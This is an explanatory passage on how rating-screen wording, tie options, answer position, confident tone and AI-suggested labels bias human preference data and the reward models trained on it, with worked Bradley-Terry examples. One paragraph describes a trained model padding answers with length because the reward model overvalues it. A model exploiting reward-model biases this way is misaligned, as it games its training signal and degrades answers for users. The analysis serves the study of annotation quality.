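In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, developers want to record what raters themselves believe, and disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive labelling, developers want raters to apply one standard set out in the guidelines, and disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. A researcher studying public opinion on hate speech needs descriptive labels, and a company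 enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues criticise most datasets for following neither approach, because their creators never chose one.

They illustrated the difference with 60 raters, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts in three groups of 20.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None beyond the short prompt | 73.9% | 0.20 |
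| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The last group's question implied a fixed standard, but without detailed guidelines its raters agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal feelings, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Asking about "criteria" evidently isn't enough to give raters shared criteria. High agreement also doesn't make a standard good, since raters can apply a bad rule consistently.

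By this distinction, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" is a prescriptive question. It is legitimate if the developer wants judgments of decision-making and describes the results that way, but misleading if the developer reports the answers as what people prefer. The same applies to chatbots. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, so the resulting "human preferences" are already heavily constrained. They compare the process to both content moderation and a survey.

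Coyne's examples show how a small change in wording can change the rater's role. "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks the rater for evidence about the community. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" asks the rater to help decide policy. Someone who thinks people take offence too easily could consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The second question also resembles Rugg's "forbid" question, so a developer who uses it to give raters more authority may also make moderate raters more reluctant to say yes.

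The distinction doesn't settle every case. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested an extra step before the rating, meant to bring raters' lived experience into the task. Harm ratings averaged 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it. The step may have helped people notice harm they would otherwise have missed, which would make the ratings better informed. Or it may have given them the impression that the researchers expected them to find harm. If the step only drew on relevant experience, it should have made the most difference to people who had some. But judging by the averages, ratings were about 0.3 points higher with the step among raters with lived experience and about 0.4 points higher among those without. Experience alone is therefore less likely to explain the increase, although the sample of 104 people is too small to compare the two groups with much confidence.

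### How wording reaches the trained model

The Bradley-Terry formula shows what happens when a wording favours some feature of an answer, such as length, caution or a friendly tone. Let r be the score that an answer would get under the question the developer meant to ask, and let f measure how much of the feature it has. The wording makes raters give the feature extra weight, β. To the raters, each answer is then worth r + βf, and the formula becomes:

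P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B + β(f_A − f_B))

Suppose the developer wants to know which answer is more useful but asks which is more thorough, and raters respond by favouring longer answers. Answers A and B are equally useful, so r_A − r_B = 0, but A is longer by one unit of f, and β is 0.4. The probability that raters choose A is then σ(0.4), or about 0.60, so A wins about 60 of 100 comparisons that should have been ties.

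Hiring more raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. With 100 raters, the share that picks A will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the biased figure of 60 per cent, and with 10,000 raters it will typically be within about half a point.

The reward model then learns the extra weight. For every pair of answers, the score difference that reproduces the raters' choices is r_A − r_B + β(f_A − f_B). The only scores that give this difference for all pairs are r + βf, plus any constant, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. So a reward model with enough data, and enough capacity to recognise the feature, learns r + βf instead of r, regardless of the number of raters.

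The error can also reverse a ranking. If B is better by 0.3, A should win about 43 of 100 comparisons. If the question's wording adds 0.4 in A's favor, A wins about 52, and the reward model scores A higher even though B is better.

In the last stage of training, the language model can write new answers with more of the feature, rather than only choosing between two existing ones. If f is length in units of 100 words, each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the score, so padding raises the score as long as it lowers the answer's real quality by less than 0.4. A bias that shifted ten choices in a hundred can therefore change the style of every answer the model writes.

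Wording that affects both answers equally does not bias a pairwise comparison. For example, if a question makes raters a little more suspicious of everything they read, f_A equals f_B and the extra term is zero. If raters scored each answer separately for harm, the same question would raise every score, just as some of Kern's layouts raised the share of tweets labelled hate speech. Pairwise comparison does not protect against wording that favours one kind of answer.

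The formula assumes that the bonus is the same for all raters and topics. In practice, some raters will ignore the hint and others will react against it, so the reward model reflects roughly the average effect.

A developer also can't find β by studying the answers to a single question. A dataset in which people truly value length looks the same as one in which the question made them favour it, because r + βf fits both. A reward model can therefore learn framing effects as though they were values, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn. Asking the question in a second way helps, but only partly. If A wins 50 per cent of comparisons under one wording and 60 per cent under another, the two wordings differ by 0.4 in their effect on the score. The developer can't tell from these numbers which wording is neutral, or whether either is, and has to decide by stating what the question was supposed to measure.

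Outsiders are in a worse position because they can rarely even see the answers. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data.

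## Side-by-side comparisons of two answers

A screen with two answers and two buttons is a closed question, regardless of the wording above it, because the rater can reply only "A" or "B". The format therefore builds in the assumptions that one answer is better, that the two are comparable, and that a single scale covers everything that matters about them.

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. If both answers say two weeks, they are equally wrong on the point that matters. If one answer says two weeks and the other is a refusal, the rater has to weigh a harmful answer against a useless one. If one is right but rude and the other is polite but slightly wrong, the rater has to decide whether the politeness makes up for the error, and two raters may decide differently.

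### When there is no button for "neither"

Since April 2023, Arena has let people vote for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes, in which 30 to 40 per cent of votes were draws. A screen with only two buttons would have recorded each of those draws as a win for one of the answers.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, and 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 have no preference. With no tie button, those 40 have to guess. If their guesses split evenly, A wins 60 to 40, and the gap between the answers' Bradley-Terry scores is about 0.4. But if A is always shown first and 30 of the 40 pick the first answer, A wins 70 to 30 and the gap doubles to about 0.85, though nobody's opinion has changed. Forcing raters with no preference to choose therefore makes any other bias in the rating screen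 more harmful.

Without a "both are bad" button, raters also can't report that neither answer is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On average, 17.1 per cent of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The extra votes replaced votes for a winner, while the number of ties held steady. Yet in 2024 the stronger model kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. The same voters also became harsher on the same pairs.

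Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as they got used to better models. The rise remained after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, although they did not have the prompts themselves. Whatever the cause, votes from a two-button screen would have produced a stable ranking and given no sign that people found more and more answers unacceptable.

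Some raters pick a winner even when they think both answers are bad. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a comparison of human and AI judges on multilingual data, people could choose a tie, but when they had marked both answers as containing made-up information, they still picked a winner 53 per cent of the time. AI judges did so 87 per cent of the time. Picking a winner can be reasonable, since one false claim may be less harmful than another, but the preference label does not record that both answers were wrong.

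The meaning of a tie is also unclear. Ranking systems usually treat it as evidence that two models are equally strong. Tang and colleagues found that ignoring ties made predictions of votes slightly more accurate, by up to 3 per cent in relative terms. Ties were about 1.4 times as likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, while the gap between the models' ratings hardly mattered. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent across pairs of Arena models and 21.1 per cent among closely matched pairs, which suggests that the gap does matter. The two studies may be counting different votes. The lower rates in the 2026 paper suggest that it leaves out "both are bad" votes, which depend more on how weak two models are than on how close they are in strength.

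A rater who can't tell which answer is right may press "tie", and the developer will think the rater judged the answers equally good. A separate "cannot tell" button would distinguish the two cases.

There is a serious argument for leaving out the tie button. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the option controversial and simulates 10,000 experiments in which people press "no preference" whenever a difference seems too small. The button made the results more precise but also made real differences look smaller. If people can faintly perceive a difference, their forced guesses will be right slightly more often than chance, and with enough raters the difference becomes detectable. This works only if nothing else on the screen influences their guesses.

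A developer also cannot safely offer the tie button and then discard the ties. In the invented example, discarding them would give A 40 of 60 votes, or 67 per cent, instead of the 60 per cent it gets if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* likewise finds that dropping ties makes differences between models look easier to detect.

### When scores and choices disagree

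Developers often treat scores and choices as interchangeable. According to Lambert, a simple way to turn scores into comparison data is to pair the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether people's scores match their choices. Raters scored single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared the same answers in pairs, choosing one or calling them equal. The choice implied by the scores matched the direct choice in only 40.6 per cent of 500 comparisons.

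That figure overstates the problem. In about 45 per cent of comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which can happen when two answers both score 5 but one looks slightly better beside the other. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2 per cent. People also disagree when they use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Scoring the match between ratings and choices in the same way gives about 63 per cent, so much of the mismatch could be ordinary disagreement between people.

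The outright reversals resemble the preference reversals that Slovic described. One reason for them is that some faults are hard to notice without a comparison. A cake recipe that omits the oven temperature may look complete by itself, but the omission is obvious beside a recipe that includes it. A rater could give the incomplete recipe a 6 because it is smoothly written and the complete but clumsy one a 5, then choose the clumsy one when they appear together. Neither judgment is a mistake, and the developer has to decide whether seeing answers separately or side by side is closer to how people will use them.

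Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, combined the two methods by showing professional translators several Japanese translations at once and asking them to score each one separately. When each translation appeared alone, the human translation averaged 75.5 out of 100 and came fifth of ten. With three on the screen, it averaged 81.3 and came third, though the scores were close enough that chance may explain the change in rank. Showing three at once also cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and brought raters' scores for the same translation closer together. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by only about half a point.

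Whether people score answers or compare them can also affect which model wins a test. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, all from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1 per cent of the time and the score-trained model's won 39.2 per cent. When people gave scores instead, the score-trained model led, but by less than a percentage point. A developer who both trains and tests on comparisons may therefore overestimate how much the training helped.

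### Position, defaults and labels

The developer decides which answer comes first, which key selects it and what labels appear beside it. These choices are not evidence about the answers, so they make the question leading if they push raters towards one answer.

The largest position effect comes from Copilot Arena, a tool that shows programmers two suggested pieces of code, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top one and Shift-Tab the bottom one, and users can also ignore both. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Copilot Arena* that users who accepted a suggestion took the top one 86 per cent of the time. They argue that this was not a reflex, because users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. But 6 seconds would be enough to read the top suggestion, find it good enough and carry on working. The top suggestion also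 had the easier key, and the effect of the key can't be separated from that of position in these data.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only the votes for the second suggestion, since people may accept the first without looking at the second. If 86 per cent of votes go to the first suggestion, only 14 per cent remain after this filtering.

Position seems to matter much less when people's task is to compare answers, as it is for raters. *PARIKSHA* repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. Zouhar and colleagues also found very little effect of position. The results in *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) are less clear. Its expert raters leaned towards the second answer, while the paper describes crowd workers as almost unbiased in one place and as favouring the first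 answer in another. AI judges also need checking for position bias, since those in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language tested.

Speed can also be a cue, because people start reading whichever answer loads first. Copilot Arena therefore waits until both suggestions are ready before showing either. Like Arena, it also hides which models wrote them until after the vote.

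*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers placed an invented statistic, such as "85% believe that System Star is better", above some pairs of answers. People followed it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from random picks. When the added sentence was an irrelevant remark about one system, such as that it likes oranges and apples, people chose that system 35 per cent of the time. The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers calculated the 25 per cent and did not measure how often people chose the same answers without the added sentence. Few developers would invent a statistic, but a "recommended" badge or a highlight around one answer could have a similar effect.

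Scale labels can favour one side too. A scale that runs "A much better, A better, A slightly better, B better" gives raters three ways to choose A and only one to choose B.

### What random order repairs

Most comparison tools show the answers in random order. This prevents a position effect from always helping the same answer, but it doesn't stop raters from favouring a position.

Suppose A is better than B by 1 point, and being shown first adds 0.4 to an answer's apparent quality. The gap then appears to be 1.4 when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second. The table compares this with a bias of the same size caused by A's length.

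| What raters favour | A wins when shown first | A wins when shown second | Average with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither position nor length | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| The first answer, by 0.4 | 80.2% | 64.6% | 72.4% |
| The longer answer (A), by 0.4 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |

Random order almost eliminates the position effect. A still wins, and a reward model would infer a gap of 0.96 instead of 1. The gap shrinks slightly because the logistic curve flattens towards 100 per cent, so A gains 7.1 percentage points from coming first but loses 8.5 from coming second.

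The loss is much greater when the position effect is as strong as in Copilot Arena. Moving an even choice to 86 per cent takes a push of about 1.8. A would then win about 94 per cent of the time when shown first and 31 per cent when shown second, averaging about 63 per cent. The better answer still wins more often, but the inferred gap is only about half the true one, and the developer needs many more votes to detect it.

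Showing the two answers in random order doesn't stop length from influencing the rater's choice, because the longer answer is longer on either side of the screen. The same is true of a company's name if it always appears beside that company's answers. The developer can remove the name, but can't adjust the length without changing the answer itself.

### The case of a confident wrong answer

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. One answer is "It certainly opened in 1887." The other is "I believe it was 1889, but I'm not completely sure." The second is right, but a rater who doesn't know the date may well choose the first.

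Confident wording differs from a position effect because it is part of the answer. The developer can swap the two answers without changing either one, but removing "certainly" produces a different answer. Both effects produce wrong labels, and a confident tone is no better evidence about the date than a place on the left of the screen. But the developer needs to know about the confident error, since it will fool users too. If a persuasive answer were enough to make a question leading, nobody could ask a neutral question about persuasive text.

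Formatting is harder to classify. A model may mark a word for emphasis, which the rating screen displays as bold type. The bold type is part of the answer if users will see it too. If the answers are for a voice assistant, users won't see it, so displaying it gives raters a cue that isn't part of the answer.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a confident tone hides errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer assertively or cautiously. Paid raters marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Raters marked factual errors at a lower rate than the researchers did, and the gap was 5.3 percentage points for cautious answers, 16.2 for ordinary ones and 22.3 for assertive ones. Raters also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers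 found fewer.

Another group rated overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more confident. The researchers' own checks were not fully independent, because they knew what they were testing for. The models, which included Llama 2, are long outdated, but the finding is mainly about the people who read their answers.

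Long answers can have a similar advantage. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write answers with deliberate flaws, and turned people's choices between answers into ratings like those used in chess. Among crowd workers, answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, rated 1025. Correct answers of about 50 words rated 970, implying that crowd workers would choose the longer, wrong answer about 58 per cent of the time. Among raters with at least a master's degree, the wrong answers rated 892 and the correct ones 1029, implying that these raters would choose the correct answer about 69 per cent of the time. Both groups had the same instructions, so the wording of the question can't explain why their choices differed. Asking crowd workers separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language did not significantly improve their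 judgments.

### How a few formatted answers can change a reward model

People also tend to vote for answers in certain formats. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a set of Arena votes, 38.8 per cent of winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7 per cent of losing ones. Winning answers also used bold type more often and were about 32 words longer on average. These figures can't show whether people voted for the lists or better answers happened to contain more of them.

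To test how easily a reward model learns such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list or bold type from a dataset of comparisons. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the formatted one was labeled the better one. They tested each reward model on new pairs of answers that also differed only in format.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers bold type |
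|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed the formatted answers, so 0.14 per cent is at most about 100 pairs. The reward model probably learned so much from so few pairs because nothing in the remaining data contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, some answers with lists lose, which should weaken the effect. Even so, a developer can't assume a bias is harmless just because it affects less than 1 per cent of the labels.

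## Answers suggested by a model

Many developers have a model label their data and then ask raters to check the labels. Researchers call this pre-annotation. A rater might see a customer's message already labelled "complaint", or a chatbot's reply already marked "accurate", and either accept the label or change it. According to *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), pre-annotation can take less time and money than labelling by hand and produce more accurate labels than the model would alone.

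Showing raters a model's suggested answer is like asking them, "The AI says this is correct. Do you agree?" They may accept a label they would never have chosen themselves. Over-reliance means following suggestions so readily that accuracy falls when the suggestion is wrong.

### Why reviewers accept a wrong suggestion

Survey organisations have a similar problem when they sort written answers into categories. One employee reads "I deliver bread for a bakery" and wrongly files the job under "baker", and a second employee who can see that decision checks it. Survey researchers call this dependent verification. In 2012, Lyberg and colleagues gave four reasons why the second employee may leave the error uncorrected, and Beck and colleagues apply them to people who check a model's labels.

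People try to save effort. Accepting a suggested label takes one click, while rejecting it may mean rereading the text and then finding the right label or explaining what was wrong.

Raters also use shortcuts. After seeing several good suggestions, a rater may decide that the model is reliable and stop judging each label separately.

Liking or trusting the source can outweigh reasoning, so a rater who is enthusiastic about AI may accept a label that a sceptic would question.

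Finally, people expect a system to follow some logic, so if a model's label looks odd, a rater may assume it is based on something they missed.

A developer might reduce the first problem by paying raters for more time, but a careful rater with plenty of time can still trust the source too much or invent a reason for a mistake.

### Twenty themes and a list of suggested tags

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how much suggestions change labels when several answers are plausible. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Raters chose from 20 themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "not wanting to get the virus", and could pick several or none.

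One group saw no suggestions. Another saw the words "Suggested tags" below the excerpt, followed by the themes GPT-4 had chosen. A third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, and a fourth saw GPT-4's choices highlighted in the form itself. In each group, five raters labelled each excerpt. Including further tests with another model and conversations from Boston, the experiment involved 410 raters.

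The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the raters also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| Raters who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighted labels produced the highest overlap, 38 per cent, at the threshold of all five raters. Telling raters that the tags came from AI did not protect them, since the overlap at the usual threshold of three raters stayed above 80 per cent. This disclosure also made no notable difference to how helpful they found the tags.

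Raters took longer with GPT-4's suggested tags, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds on an excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question that asked the assisted groups to judge the suggestions. Those groups felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did about as well as the unassisted group on questions that checked their understanding. This suggests that they hadn't stopped reading.

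The suggestions also changed which themes seemed common in the conversations. Unaided raters applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while raters who saw GPT-4's tags as plain text applied it to 19. A health department using the assisted labels would conclude that data played a much larger part in people's decisions about vaccines than one using the unaided labels would.

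That conclusion could be correct. With 20 themes to consider, a rater can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Or GPT-4 may have understood the theme more broadly than people do, and raters may have accepted its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues compared the assisted labels with those of unaided raters, who often disagreed with each other. The researchers had no independent standard to show which set was better.

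### Why agreement and scores rise

Raters who have all seen the same suggestion can agree without being right, as can coders who share slanted instructions. A developer who saw only the assisted labels might still take the higher agreement as a sign of quality.

Suppose a theme fits an excerpt so loosely that each rater has a 50 per cent chance of ticking it. If five raters decide independently, at least three will tick it half the time, and all five will tick it only 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose a model suggests the theme, and each rater accepts the suggestion without thinking half the time and otherwise decides as before. Each rater then has a 75 per cent chance of ticking it, so at least three will tick it about 90 per cent of the time, and all five about 24 per cent of the time.

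These invented figures rise much as those in the experiment do. They would be the same even if the suggestion were wrong, because the calculation does not depend on whether the theme fits.

Beck and colleagues warn that studies reporting good results from pre-annotation often measure quality by agreement. They also cite a 2010 study in which errors were more systematic with pre-annotation and more random without it. Random errors are easier to average out.

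The model's test score rises for a related reason. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × shared labels / (model's labels + raters' labels)

The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against labels from unaided raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen GPT-4's tags as plain text.

Suppose a model and a group of raters each apply a theme to ten excerpts, and five of the excerpts are the same. The model's F1 score against these raters is 10/20, or 0.5. A second group sees the model's labels first. Its choices match the first group's, except that it adds three excerpts the model had labeled and leaves out two the model had not. It therefore labels eleven excerpts, eight of which the model also labeled, so F1 is 16/21, or 0.76. The model's labels are the same in both cases, and the score is higher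 because they influenced the second group's answers.

Testing a different model from the one that suggested the labels might not solve this. Llama 3.1, the other model in the experiment, scored 0.44 against unaided raters' labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's. The two models' labels were closer to each other than either model's were to the raters'. Labels that raters had adopted from GPT-4 would therefore probably have raised Llama's score too.

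Suggestions can bias a reward model in the same way that slanted wording can. If the screen marks one answer as recommended by AI, and the recommending model consistently favours a feature such as caution, the reward model may learn to favour that feature too.

### Checking the AI's figures against a table

Suggestions might do less harm when the right answer is also on the screen. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. One screen showed 533 as a company's "Scope 3" emissions in 2020 "according to the AI", with the question "Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) Unlike the witnesses in experiments on the misinformation effect, these raters could look at the original while they answered.

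The researchers wrote the suggested figures by hand rather than using an AI's, so that they could control which ones were wrong. They imitated errors that language models had made on similar tables. Everyone checked the same ten tables. The suggestions for the first three were either all correct or all incorrect. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which had incorrect suggestions.

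The researchers made four predictions, three based on Lyberg's reasons and one about pay. They made no prediction about raters expecting a system to follow some logic, because they could not observe what raters assumed.

| Prediction | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raters correct less when it takes more work | Half had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's | Fewer corrections |
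| Early suggestions shape later judgments | The first three were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference |
| Attitudes to AI affect accuracy | Some had answered a questionnaire at least a week earlier | Sceptics were more accurate |
| A bonus improves accuracy | Half could earn £0.75 by finishing in the top tenth | No meaningful difference |

Having to enter a figure made raters accept more wrong figures, as predicted, but it also made them reject fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68 per cent among those who had to enter a figure and 66 per cent among those who didn't, and this small difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for other characteristics of the raters. Whether pushing raters towards "correct" does harm depends on how often the AI is right.

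The same caution applies to the finding about sceptics, who caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helped because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 70 per cent of errors and accepts 80 per cent of correct figures, while a more trusting rater catches 50 per cent and accepts 90 per cent. On those seven tables, the sceptic would be about 74 per cent accurate and the trusting rater about 67 per cent. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the sceptic would be 79 per cent accurate and the trusting rater 86 per cent. A developer who hired sceptics because of this experiment might therefore get less accurate labels on average, even though the sceptics would catch more of the model's mistakes.

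The researchers also couldn't assign raters' attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect how well they read a table. Fewer than half of the raters had answered the questionnaire.

How often raters caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on any of the experimental changes. Raters caught 82 per cent of typing errors, such as two digits in the wrong order, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of errors that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, which were in the instructions and at the bottom of every screen.

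The study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show whether raters missed errors because they relied too much on the AI. People who did not understand the rules might have made the same mistakes alone. One of the tables supports this explanation. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was correct, but recognising that required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent of raters judged it correctly. The rest wrongly disagreed with the AI, so over-reliance can't explain their error.

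The bonus may have failed for the same reason, since money can make people try harder but doesn't teach them accounting rules. It was also small, and most raters could not expect to win it.

### Evidence, explanations and verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, included an unassisted group and varied what the AI showed. Participants judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Three raters trained in fact-checking had already judged each sentence to provide the answer key.

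The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, so if 31 of 50 usable runs returned "accurate", its confidence was 62 per cent.

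Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual raters without help 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3 per cent. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the raters' vote otherwise raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

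Those 280 sentences are where people have the most to add, and also where an AI's opinion is most likely to mislead them. Jain and colleagues therefore used them to compare ten conditions, with different raters in each:

- no assistance
- the AI's search results alone
- search results together with the quotations it had selected as evidence
- six combinations of its reasoning, verdict and confidence, some of which also included the evidence
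- a "debate", in which the AI presented one full case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The table shows how often individual raters were right in some of these conditions. The last two columns separate sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, including in conditions where raters did not see it.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
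|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper also gives 69.3 per cent overall for raters without assistance, which would make the gain from evidence 4 points instead of 6. The lower figure for unassisted raters is more likely to be right, because it matches the two columns beside it. The 45 per cent is calculated from the other figures in its row.

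Evidence made raters more accurate when the AI was right and didn't detectably reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters over-relied on the AI whenever they saw its verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence. Verdicts alone, and reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, but chance could explain those drops.

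Raters relied too much on the AI despite several warnings. They read in the instructions that the AI was still learning and could make mistakes, and saw a reminder on screen that its information might be misleading. In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

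A quotation leads raters less than a verdict does, perhaps because it gives them something to check. Raters could usually work out the verdict from this AI's reasoning, even when the screen didn't show the verdict, because the reasoning explained whether each claim was accurate. Quotations can still steer raters, since the AI chooses which ones they see. If it found three pages supporting a false claim and missed the one that refuted it, a rater who relied on its selection would probably be misled.

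The result for evidence is promising but not very firm. A gap as large as the one between evidence and no assistance would occur by chance about 2 times in 100. But the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, and if those comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would look this good by luck would be nearly one in five. Evidence was also significantly better than the debate and the verdict shown with its confidence, but not the other kinds of assistance.

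The debate avoided over-reliance but didn't make raters more accurate. Those who read both cases were right 64.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those who worked alone, though the difference could be chance. They had at least twice as much text to read as raters in any other condition, and may have ignored it. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so a better version might help more. Raters who saw only search results were right 68.7 per cent of the time, which was also about as often as those without help.

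Raters were slower with every kind of assistance, and slowest when they had only search results. This result and Schroeder's timings are reasons to doubt that suggestions save time unless raters accept them without checking.

### Help that stops helping

Jain and colleagues then repeated the evidence condition with several raters for each sentence. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5 per cent of the time. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3 per cent, the best result in the paper.

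However, this test was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In a later round, unassisted raters reached 74.1 per cent on the same difficult sentences, almost matching the evidence group in the earlier test. On the whole set they reached 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round.

For these practised raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. People who can already find and judge sources have less to gain from an AI's help, but they can still abandon a correct answer by deferring to it. Raters could take part in more than one condition in this round, so this comparison is less well controlled than the earlier one.

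A developer who tests an assistant on newcomers could therefore choose a display that later makes the same people less accurate. A display that harmed accuracy one year might also raise it the next, if the AI improves faster than the raters. The fact-checker in these experiments was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

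There is a good case for showing a rater the answer of a model that is usually right. Suppose that suggestions raise a rater's accuracy by g percentage points when the model is right and lower it by h points when the model is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, the average change is:

p × g − (1 − p) × h

In Jain's experiment, evidence with reasoning and a verdict raised participants' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. At those rates, the suggestions would help on average if the AI was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of the difficult sentences, so the average gain was small. It was right on 87.7 per cent of the whole set, where the average gain would be about 11 points at the same rates.

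That is only a rough estimate, because people may respond differently to easy sentences. But Jain and colleagues found that assisted raters did better than unassisted ones over the whole set. A charity that wants to sort thousands of letters by topic and can tolerate some errors might reasonably give its volunteers a model's suggestions.

The assisted raters were still less accurate than the AI alone. This seems to be common. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI frequently do worse than the better of the two alone. A developer who only wants accurate labels could save money by leaving the raters out.

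Average accuracy is the wrong measure if the developer wants people to find the AI's mistakes. An AI that is right on 87.7 per cent of 1,000 sentences makes 123 errors. At the rates in the table, a rater without assistance would catch about 76 of them, and a rater who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict would catch about 55. The second rater's labels would be more accurate overall but would correct the AI less often. A model trained on those labels will learn more of the AI's errors.

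Better models make this conflict harder to notice. As p rises, suggestions look more useful on average, and the remaining errors affect the score less. Those errors may also be harder to spot. Strong models rarely swap digits, and raters in Beck's experiment caught most swapped digits but missed most conceptual mistakes.

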